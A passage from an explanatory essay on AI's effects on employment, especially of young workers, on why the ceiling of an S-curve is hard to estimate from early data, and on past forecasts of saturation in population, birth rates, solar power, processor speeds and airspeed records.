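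Workers may fare better than horses did because many people want a person to teach their children or play music for them. Horses never benefited from a preference on that scale. Suppose customers always spend 20% of their money on work that they want a person to do. Workers then receive at least 20% of all income, however capable machines become. Today they receive roughly 60%. If total income grew fivefold, 20% of it would equal all of today's income, so workers as a group would earn more than they do now. This calculation depends on the preference lasting, and bank customers also seemed to like dealing with a person until most of them found the phone more convenient.

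### The Luddites and Engels' pause

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Their fears about their own trades were well founded, even though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who fears new technology for no good reason. Handloom weavers, for example, earned less than half as much in the 1830s as in 1805. Many Luddites were skilled men who objected that employers were using machines to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained labour. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

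Wages were slow to rise for other workers too. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which allow for changes in prices, grew by only 12%. Allen named this period Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in 1845. Wages then grew faster than output, with real wages rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 and output per worker by 90%.

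Allen's explanation is that the new machines made capital more profitable, and a larger share of income went to its owners. They invested much of this income, but capital per worker took decades to grow enough to push wages up. Other historians put more weight on the long wars with France, which made food expensive, and on a population that roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840. Gregory Clark's wage estimates show faster growth than Allen's, so historians also dispute the length of the pause.

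The absence of lasting mass unemployment is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A weaver who was 20 in 1805 was 55 when wages began to rise quickly. Even if AI leaves enough jobs for everyone, most people's pay could stagnate for much of their working lives.

### Young workers in 2026

The most discussed evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

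Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown like the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already had. The falls were largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

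Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish that AI was the cause. When they compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, the gap for young workers is 17.9 percentage points. It shrinks to 8.0 after they allow for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates in each occupation. With a standard error of 5.7, that is compatible with effects ranging from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. The share of graduates accounts for most of the reduction. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, but AI may also be best at the work graduates do, in which case this adjustment removes part of its real effect.

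Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to train and supervise when they work from home, and many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When both were included in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

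The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The key point in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a comment on Lambert and Schindler's paper, is that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The Harvard economist David Deming makes the same argument in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

Remote work does not fully explain the payroll data, however. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 17.9-point gap fell only to 15.2. The gap has also kept widening, although the move to remote work came early in the decade. Both groups could be right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the number of young people employed, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hires. Remote work plausibly started the decline and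 AI has since added to it, but neither study shows how much each contributed.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern in US government records. In the fifth of industry-and-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, which is hard to attribute to AI alone because few firms were using it in early 2023.

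Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work and AI use at work might by then have been common enough to affect employment. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

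This result is compatible with the payroll data, because young people may have avoided unemployment by taking jobs they wanted less. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a hotel is one fewer worker in an exposed occupation, but is not unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the fall in exposed ones, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

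For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms about how AI would affect hiring over the next two years. On a scale where 3 means no effect and lower numbers mean less hiring, the average was 2.68 for beginners and 2.83 for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise because firms would want them to supervise AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them as well. In an experiment within the survey, managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a beginner when the job required judgement. They seem to decide largely by task, as the task model assumes.

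### Losses appear before gains

These studies are good enough to rule out one forecast, that AI would cause mass unemployment by the middle of 2026. Total employment in the ADP sample grew by 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Those figures somewhat overstate growth because the sample leaves out firms that closed, but a collapse in employment would still be visible.

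Current employment figures can't show whether employment will recover in the occupations that have lost young workers. If AI is destroying jobs now, the figures for 2026 could look much the same whether or not it will create as many by 2040. Comparisons with earlier technologies at the same age have this problem too. Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025) describes a study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution of how the mix of occupations changed after computers, the internet and ChatGPT arrived. After 33 months, AI's effect did not look much different from the others. But computers and the internet did change the mix of jobs later, so small effects in the first three years are weak evidence about the next twenty.

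Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses appear in statistics before job gains, because established firms can cut staff at once while new firms need years to grow. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of all jobs on company payrolls.

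However, a new firm cannot lose jobs in its first year, so these totals would look similar in a period without computers. A better test is whether the industries most exposed to automation first lost jobs at old firms and later gained them at new ones. Esposito and Zhang find clear evidence of the early losses, but their estimate of the later gains is smaller than its margin of error.

Their model also suggests that a slow change would be hard to detect. If AI made firms much more efficient overnight, paid hours would fall by 4.6% at once. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would dip by only a quarter of a percent. In data up to early 2026, they find no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs it gained or lost. They note that their model predicts this, but that one would also see no relation if AI had no effect on jobs.

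Whether the past is still a good guide depends on how long new tasks stay with people, as well as how many new jobs appear. In 2023, for example, companies advertised well-paid jobs for "prompt engineers", who wrote instructions for language models. Within about two years most of those advertisements had gone, partly because newer models understood ordinary requests and partly because other employees had learned to write the instructions themselves. One short-lived job is weak evidence, but if many other new tasks supported jobs so briefly, AI would be breaking with the pattern that let employment recover from earlier machines.

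## Why an S-curve's ceiling cannot be read from early data

Forecasters who argue that AI will soon level off because every exponential flattens need to know roughly where the ceiling is. Curve-fitting software will produce an estimate from almost any rising series, but while growth is still close to exponential, that estimate depends more on the fitting method than on the data.

### The logistic curve

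In exponential growth, the relative growth rate (growth per unit of time divided by the current level) stays constant. In logistic growth it falls steadily as the level rises:

relative growth rate = k × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, such as the number of people infected so far, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when y is tiny. The braking term, 1 − y/L, starts near 1, so early growth is almost exponential, and reaches 0 when y equals L.

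Growth per unit of time is this rate multiplied by y, or k × y × (1 − y/L), which is greatest when y is half of L. A logistic curve therefore has its inflection point exactly halfway up. As a function of time t, with the inflection point at time t₀, the curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

An epidemic slows as people become immune. Once half the population has had the disease, about half of an infected person's contacts can no longer catch it. Growth in an animal population slows as food and space run short, and sales of a new product slow as sellers run out of people who have not yet bought it.

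The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the curve in the 1830s and 1840s to describe population growth. According to *S-curve networks and an approximate method for estimating degree distributions* (2010), other researchers neglected it until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered its uses in the 1920s.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, names the logistic and Gompertz curves as the S-curves that technology forecasters use most. A Gompertz curve's relative growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of L/y, where L is the ceiling and y is the current level. Its absolute growth is therefore fastest at about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. If growth peaks at a level of 100, the ceiling is 200 on a logistic curve and 272 on a Gompertz curve.

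Marketing researchers often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969:

new buyers per year = (p + q × S/m) × (m − S)

S is the number of people who have bought so far and m is the ceiling, so m − S possible buyers remain. The coefficient p covers people who buy on their own initiative, and q covers those who imitate earlier buyers. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* uses a market of 100,000 people with p = 0.01 and q = 0.20. In the first year, 1,000 people buy. When half the market has bought, sales run at 0.11 × 50,000, or 5,500 a year.

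### Two ceilings with the same beginning

Take two logistic curves with the same k, one with a ceiling of 100 and one with a ceiling of 1,000. Their relative growth rates are:

| Level (y) | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99k | 0.999k |
| 5 | 0.95k | 0.995k |
| 20 | 0.80k | 0.98k |
| 50 | 0.50k | 0.95k |

At a level of 5, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the growth rate by less than 5%. Forecasters don't know k either, and choosing a slightly lower k for the higher ceiling removes most of this difference.

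For example, suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and almost doubles each year at first. Its yearly values are 1, 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3 and 56.4. This is the earlier example of 1,000 firms at a tenth of the size. The next table shows how closely a logistic curve with the wrong ceiling, 1,000, can follow these numbers.

| Data up to year | Share of the true ceiling reached | Largest gap between the wrong curve and the data |
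|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 24% | 5% |
| 6 | 39% | 11% |
| 7 | 56% | 21% |

The wrong curve that follows the first four numbers to within 1% reaches 458 in year 10. The true curve reaches 91.

Gaps of 5% are easy to miss in real data. Even solar prices, which fell steadily, had typical yearly shocks of about 15%. With errors of 10%, a forecaster would struggle to rule out the tenfold higher ceiling until the quantity had reached about 40% of the lower one.

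A popular check for logistic growth requires the forecaster to choose the ceiling, L, in advance. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends plotting y/(L − y), the current level divided by the distance left to the ceiling, because this ratio grows exactly exponentially on a logistic curve. But in the early years a wrong L gives nearly as straight a line on a logarithmic scale as the right one, so the check does little to identify the ceiling.

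Measuring more often may add little information about an S-curve's ceiling. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated epidemics with the standard model, in which people move from susceptible to infectious to recovered. They tested how much a researcher could learn as the outbreak went on. The initial growth rate became clear quickly, but the final size of the outbreak often remained uncertain. When all the observations came from before the peak, increasing their number from 10 to 40 made little difference to the estimates in the study.

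### Identifiable in principle and in practice

Statisticians call a quantity in a model identifiable if different values of it would always produce different data, or different patterns of data where chance plays a part. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable because the curve has three unknowns, k, L and t₀, and three exact measurements at different times determine all of them.

Measurement errors can leave a quantity nearly unknown in practice even when it is identifiable in principle. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a logistic model fitted to data from the early and middle stages of growth still had an identifiable ceiling, but the range of plausible values was extremely wide.

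Late data, by contrast, can reveal the ceiling without revealing the growth rate. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) considers a population of microbes that has reached its ceiling and fluctuates around it. Researchers could estimate the ceiling from a tally of how often the population was each size, but they could not estimate the growth rate from it, however long the record. For that, they would need the measurements in order, which would show how fast the population recovers from a disturbance.

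The problem is worse if the curve might not be logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, constructed S-curves whose early data contain no information about the ceiling at all. They replaced the logistic braking term with one that has no effect during the first half of the climb:

braking term = 1 while y is below L/2, and 2 − 2y/L after that

With a ceiling of 100, the quantity grows at the full rate k until it reaches 50. The rate then falls to half of k at 75 and to zero at 100. With a ceiling of 1,000, the full rate continues until 500. The two curves are identical below 50, so even unlimited perfect measurements in that range could not distinguish them. The growth rate begins to fall only at the inflection point, so earlier data give no warning of the slowdown.

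Exponential growth that has not yet slowed is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is far away, and it does not favor forecasts that growth will continue over forecasts that it will stop.

Real technologies can behave somewhat like this if their early users differ from later ones. Enthusiasts may buy a device because it is new, while their neighbours buy it only if it saves money. The first years of sales then come entirely from enthusiasts and don't show how many neighbours will buy it. Sandberg and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with two simulated epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. The groups differed in immunity and in how soon infected people became infectious. Case numbers were the same in both epidemics for 18 days and then diverged widely.

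A forecaster can still assume that growth is logistic and calculate a ceiling, but the ceiling's apparent precision comes from the assumption. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty".

### Why fitted ceilings are often too low

Errors in a fitted ceiling are often in the same direction. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates. Until the true inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast. They also found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. The two results are linked because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point.

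A forecaster who always puts the ceiling at twice the current level will keep underestimating a curve whose true ceiling is 1,000. In year 4 the level is 16 and she predicts a ceiling of 32. In year 6 it is 60 and she predicts 120. In year 8 it is 204 and she predicts 408. Each time, her curve fits the past data well and she predicts that growth is about to slow.

Someone who knows nothing about the ceiling can reasonably guess that it is twice the current level. One standard way of expressing ignorance about the size of something gives even odds that the ceiling is above or below that guess. It is a mistake, however, to treat the guess as a finding from the data.

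Sandberg and colleagues also tested whether outside knowledge of the growth rate helps. They took five early points, the highest at 0.27, from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added random errors of about 0.05 to each. They estimated the ceiling from these points and repeated the procedure 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it.

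The averages overstate the support for this remedy. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. If those figures describe the spread across the 500 repetitions, the typical error was about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. Knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias but didn't make the typical forecast more accurate. The test also started by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The middle of that range is 1, so an average estimate near 1 does not show that the data revealed the ceiling.

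Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves for decades, describes the same bias in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field. He writes that, whatever program one uses, the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. Larger errors in the data make this worse, because they let curves with lower ceilings fit.

The best evidence from real products comes from marketing. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined the Bass model, whose estimated ceiling is often close to the number of buyers in the last period of data. For twelve innovations, they refitted the model as they added later observations. On average, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% when the number of buyers grew by 10%. At that ratio, the estimated ceiling rises by about 43% each time the number of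 buyers doubles.

Some of this could have happened because the Bass model was wrong for those products, or because prices fell and the true market grew. To rule these out, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise. The estimated ceilings still rose in much the same way. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimate could be 20% too low. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, fewer, or further from the ceiling. For six innovations, they also tried more flexible models with extra coefficients, and the estimates shifted even more as new data arrived.

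Fitted ceilings can also be too high. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a 2002 reply to Van den Bulte and Lilien, found that the estimates can move in either direction, depending on how lopsided the true curve is. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* reports that models fitted to simulated outbreaks during their exponential phase generally overestimated the peak in hospital admissions. A forecaster therefore can't correct a fitted ceiling simply by adding 20%.

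### A slowdown can precede more growth

Estimates of an S-curve's ceiling can fail even when made after growth has visibly slowed, as the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain shows. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted an epidemic model to daily case numbers up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into a national lockdown. Growth in cases had already slowed, and the model matched the data well, but its plausible projections ranged from a peak within weeks to continued exponential growth. The lockdown brought a peak in 26% of them and only slowed the spread in the other 74%.

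Cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, partly because an outcome with a 26% chance is not rare, and partly because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the plausible end dates for the epidemic spanned about three months.

In an epidemic model by Castro and colleagues, growth can slow for a long time without stopping, because some people keep working or ignore the stay-at-home measures. In one example, the number of infected people at first doubles in less than two days. As people stay at home, growth slows until the number doubles about once a month, and it then continues at that rate. The slowdown looks like the upper part of an S-curve, but it leads to slower exponential growth, which ends only when the measures become stricter or the disease runs out of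 people to infect.

They then used this example to generate artificial data with no gaps or errors, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The plausible courses of the epidemic still diverged, and 3% of them wrongly showed it under control. This does not contradict the fact that three exact points determine a logistic curve, because their statistical method allowed for errors even though the data had none. Epidemiologists cannot safely assume that real data are free of errors.

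Forecasters usually recognise a turning point only after it has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied an S-curve method to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had two waves. The method would have detected the outbreak's three turning points five to ten days after they occurred. One of them was the start of the second wave, which a single S-curve fitted to the first wave could not have predicted.

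### What follows from "all exponentials end"

The argument behind the slogan is that a quantity growing by a constant percentage will eventually exceed any fixed limit, and that the quantity in question depends on something finite, such as people, energy or money. If both premises are true, its growth rate must fall at some point.

Even if a quantity's growth rate must eventually fall, we cannot infer when it will fall or how large the quantity will be by then. Nor can we infer that the quantity will level off along an S-curve. A deer population, for example, can overshoot its food supply and crash. The growth rate can also fall without the quantity approaching any ceiling. If a quantity increases by 10 every year, its growth rate is 10% when it stands at 100 and 1% when it stands at 1,000, but it never stops rising. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) points out that choosing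 a logistic curve to describe slowing growth already assumes an upper limit.

Even a rough estimate of the limit makes the argument more useful, because exponential growth can reach a very high limit quickly. If a quantity doubles every year, it reaches a limit a thousand times its present level in about ten years, and one a million times its present level in about twenty. A forecaster who is unsure of the limit by a factor of a thousand is therefore unsure of the date by only about ten years. By the same arithmetic, anyone who expects yearly doubling to last a century must believe that the quantity can grow by a factor of about 10³⁰.

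### When to extend an exponential

Critics of exponential charts fairly object that the exponential is also the wrong model in the long run, because it leaves out the end of growth even though its users know that growth must end. An investor who never considers when a boom will stop can lose as much money as one who gets the date wrong. On this view, an S-curve with an uncertain ceiling at least has the right general shape.

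Defenders of the exponential reply that it is a local approximation, like a flat map of a city. The map is accurate enough to walk by even though the Earth is round, and a globe with the wrong radius would not improve on it.

To see when each side is right, suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 100. One forecaster assumes its current growth rate will continue. Another fits an S-curve and puts the ceiling at twice the current level, the common error described by Sandberg and colleagues. Both predict the quantity's level one doubling time ahead, calculated from its current growth rate.

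| Current level | True later level | Exponential forecast | S-curve with its ceiling at twice the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.8 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 37 | 40 | 32 |
| 50 | 80 | 100 | 80 |

When the quantity is at 5, the exponential is less than 2% too high and the S-curve is 19% too low. At 50, the S-curve is exactly right because the quantity really is at its inflection point, while the exponential is 25% too high. The two errors are about equal when the quantity reaches 28% of its ceiling.

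Both methods do badly over longer periods. If the first forecaster looks three doublings ahead from a level of 5, she predicts 40. The S-curve forecast is just under 10, and the true level is 32.

An exponential curve is therefore better for forecasting the next doubling or so, as long as any fall in the growth rate is small enough to be noise in the data. It is no use for predicting the end of growth, so a chart of it should stop after a few years. An S-curve is better once growth has clearly been slowing for some time, or when forecasters know the ceiling from another source.

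### Knowledge from outside the curve

The number of people or households that could adopt a product sets an upper limit on its ceiling, although the true ceiling may be much lower. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the spread starts to die down once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. That share is 50% if R₀ is 2 and 75% if R₀ is 4. R₀ is very uncertain early in an epidemic of a new disease.

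Some forecasters trust an S-curve once the data have passed a third of its ceiling. This rule is reasonable if the ceiling comes from independent evidence, but circular if the ceiling is estimated by fitting the curve to the same data. A fit that puts the ceiling at twice the current level will pass the test even if that ceiling is wrong.

Forecasters also have to decide which quantity has a ceiling. The number of phone owners levels off, but the number of phones ever sold keeps rising as people replace them. Modis notes that many people who fitted S-curves to total COVID-19 infections were disappointed. He found that in most of the United States, it was the number of new infections per day that followed an S-curve, twice between March and July 2020. He attributes each plateau to the level of infection that Americans were willing to tolerate, and nobody could have calculated that level from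 the country's population.

Forecasters can learn the growth rate from similar cases, such as earlier outbreaks of the same disease. In the simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, knowing the growth rate reduced the bias in the estimated ceiling but not the typical error, so it is probably the least useful of these remedies when a forecaster has only a few noisy data points.

When such knowledge is unavailable, Modis advises fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and favouring the highest ceiling, if there is a good reason for it. Giving recent data more weight usually produces the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, or as a maximum if the braking is likely to be strong while the quantity is still small. Their advice therefore also depends on some idea of what will slow the growth.

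Knowing what will slow growth can make it much easier to estimate the ceiling. During Brazil's Zika epidemic of 2015–16, early case numbers alone gave poor forecasts of the total. But the mosquitoes that spread the disease become scarce from May each year, so *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* concluded that the turning point would probably come before May 2016. With the turning point fixed in advance at a plausible date, the paper's estimates of the final total stabilised as more data came in. They were most accurate when the assumed date was close to the true one.

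Whether a ceiling lasts also depends on what slowed the growth. After Spain's first wave of Covid-19, the curve of total cases had nearly flattened, mostly because of the lockdown. The curve's shape alone could not show whether the virus was running out of people to infect. Researchers tested about 60,000 people for antibodies that spring and found that only about 5% of the population had been infected. When the government lifted the lockdown, cases rose again within weeks.

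## How earlier predictions of saturation turned out

Forecasters have announced ceilings for more than a century, and the dates of many of their forecasts have passed.

### The population of the United States

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the census counts from 1790 to 1910. The curve levelled off at 197 million people. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, reported that the curve had been 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.25% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940.

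The table adds later censuses and a rival forecast, which extends the 1900–1910 growth rate of 21% a decade. All figures are in millions.

| Year | Census | Logistic curve | 21% growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 106 | 107 | 111 |
| 1930 | 123 | 122 | 135 |
| 1940 | 132 | 136 | 163 |
| 1950 | 151 | 149 | 197 |
| 1960 | 179 | 159 | 239 |
| 1970 | 203 | 168 | 289 |
| 2000 | 281 | 185 | 512 |

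In 1950, forty years after the last census Pearl and Reed used, their curve was still within 2% of the actual count. The population passed their predicted ceiling in the 1960s, but the logistic curve was still more accurate than the exponential in every row of the table. Growth had already slowed from 35% a decade in the 1790s to 21%, so Pearl and Reed had good reason to expect more slowing, but much less reason to name the level at which growth would end.

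Pearl and Reed's 1920 logistic curve for the US population had a ceiling of about twice the last census count, and its inflection point fell in 1914, four years after the data ended. This is much what Sandberg and colleagues would expect of a logistic curve fitted too early.

Adding newer census counts made the forecast for 1950 worse. Pearl and colleagues refitted the curve in 1940 and lowered its ceiling to 184 million people. The new curve gave 144 million for 1950, further from the census count than the old curve's figure. The Depression had reduced births and immigration in the 1930s, and in the refit this looked like part of the approach to the ceiling. Births per woman then rose from about 2.3 in 1940 to 3.7 in the late 1950s, during the baby boom.

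Pearl and Reed had always said that their curve would hold only if the conditions of growth, including economic and social ones, did not change seriously. This caveat is reasonable, but it lets a forecaster blame any failure on changed conditions. A later logistic curve in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, fitted to population counts up to 2000, has a ceiling of 442.5 million. The Census Bureau, which projects births, deaths and migration separately, expected in 2023 that the population would peak at about 370 million around 2080.

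### Birth rates

United Nations demographers repeatedly expected declining birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. Astral Codex Ten includes their work in a mock hall of fame of misjudged S-curves. In 2019, the UN's central projection for South Korea in the early 2020s was about 1.1 children per woman. The actual figure fell to 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly to 0.75 in 2024.

The UN relied partly on what had happened in countries where birth rates fell earlier. For several years it assumed that every country would eventually approach 1.85 children per woman. It later replaced this figure with a statistical model of other countries' recoveries from low birth rates, such as Sweden's rise from 1.5 in 1999 to nearly 2 in 2010. This was an outside view with a mostly European reference class. South Korea has so far not followed the pattern of recovery, and Sweden's rate has since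 fallen below its 1999 level.

The only certain floor for a birth rate is zero, which is too far below current rates to help with a ten-year forecast. A country at 1.1 children per woman can still lose a third of its births before the decline stops, as South Korea did.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made the best-known series of premature predictions that a technology's growth would level off. According to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace, the agency's annual World Energy Outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity in 2015, but the world installed 50 GW. By 2018 it was installing about 100 GW a year. The IEA's main scenario that year projected that yearly installations would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's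 *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By the IEA's own count, the world installed 634 GW in 2025.

The Outlook's ambitious scenarios were also low. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, who advocate a fully renewable energy supply, reviewed every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine. In a 2022 scenario for cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, solar installations peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world had nearly reached that rate by 2025.

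The IEA replies that these were not forecasts, and its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) repeats the point. The main scenario described what would happen if governments roughly kept their existing policies, so new policies could explain the gap even if the agency made no mistake.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey argues that the scenario made little sense even on those terms. Existing policies had already produced years of growth, so keeping them should not have stopped it at once. Installing a steady 100 GW a year would also have made solar modules cheaper. The world had about 500 GW in 2018, and twenty more years at that rate would bring the total to 2,500 GW, which is 2.3 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 23%, modules become about 45% cheaper, yet annual installations in the scenario do not rise. Koomey suspects that the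 IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much wind and solar power a grid could take.

Astral Codex Ten describes solar deployment as growing at the same rate every year, but that is no longer true. Yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), which uses a slightly higher count than the IEA's. The IEA expects installations to fall by 14% to 547 GW in 2026, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). That would be the first fall in over a decade.

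The main cause is China, which installed more than half of the 2025 total. The government replaced fixed prices for solar power with competitive auctions, and new installations fell 55% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EFE's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). The drop looks steeper because developers rushed to finish projects in 2025 before the rules changed.

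This time some forecasts were too high. In early 2025, the research company BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of solar installations in 2026. It had cut this to 584 GW by the time pv magazine published *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November its figure was 556 GW.

The IEA now expects 632 GW in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 level. This forecast is flat, like earlier ones, but there is now a better reason to expect a plateau. Øvrebø cites BloombergNEF's finding that several large markets are close to saturation. Solar plants there have to switch off for more hours to protect the grid, and they get lower prices for the power they sell. Cheap batteries could ease both problems, so the forecast may still turn out too low.

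### Processor clock speeds

Computer engineers made the opposite mistake with clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor runs each second. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz (million cycles a second) in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) in late 2004, doubling about every two years. In 2001 the chip industry's joint planning document, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, projected 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and nearly 29 for 2016. The fastest desktop processor in 2024 could reach 6.2 gigahertz only in short bursts.

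Heat stopped the increase. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that engineers could shrink a transistor, lower its voltage in proportion and run it faster without making the chip hotter. The table follows one such step, in which a transistor shrinks to 0.7 times its former length and width. Each number is a multiple of the value before the step.

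| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

By about 2005, chip makers could no longer lower the voltage much below one volt, because transistors built for lower voltages don't switch off completely and the leaking current produces extra heat. With the voltage fixed, each further step of shrinking the transistors and raising the clock speed would have doubled the heat per unit of area. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but stopped raising the clock speed, and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

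In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior executive at Intel, warned that if current trends continued, a chip would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. The roadmap published that year still projected that the trend would continue. The industry had solved earlier heat problems by changing the type of transistor, and it was reasonable to hope it would do so again.

### Airspeed records

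Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations of engine in the history of the official airspeed record. Propellers reached their limit first, because drag rises steeply as the blade tips approach the speed of sound. A tip's speed combines the blade's rotation with the aircraft's forward motion. If the tip turns at 250 metres a second and the aircraft flies at 750 km/h (208 metres a second), the tip moves through the air at √(250² + 208²), or 325 metres a second, which is close to the speed of sound. A propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, and piston-engined racers have added only about 100 km/h since.

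Jet engines have no propeller, so the record rose to 976 km/h in 1945 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. At such speeds, heat becomes the main difficulty. Air that an aircraft brings to a stop warms up to roughly

T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

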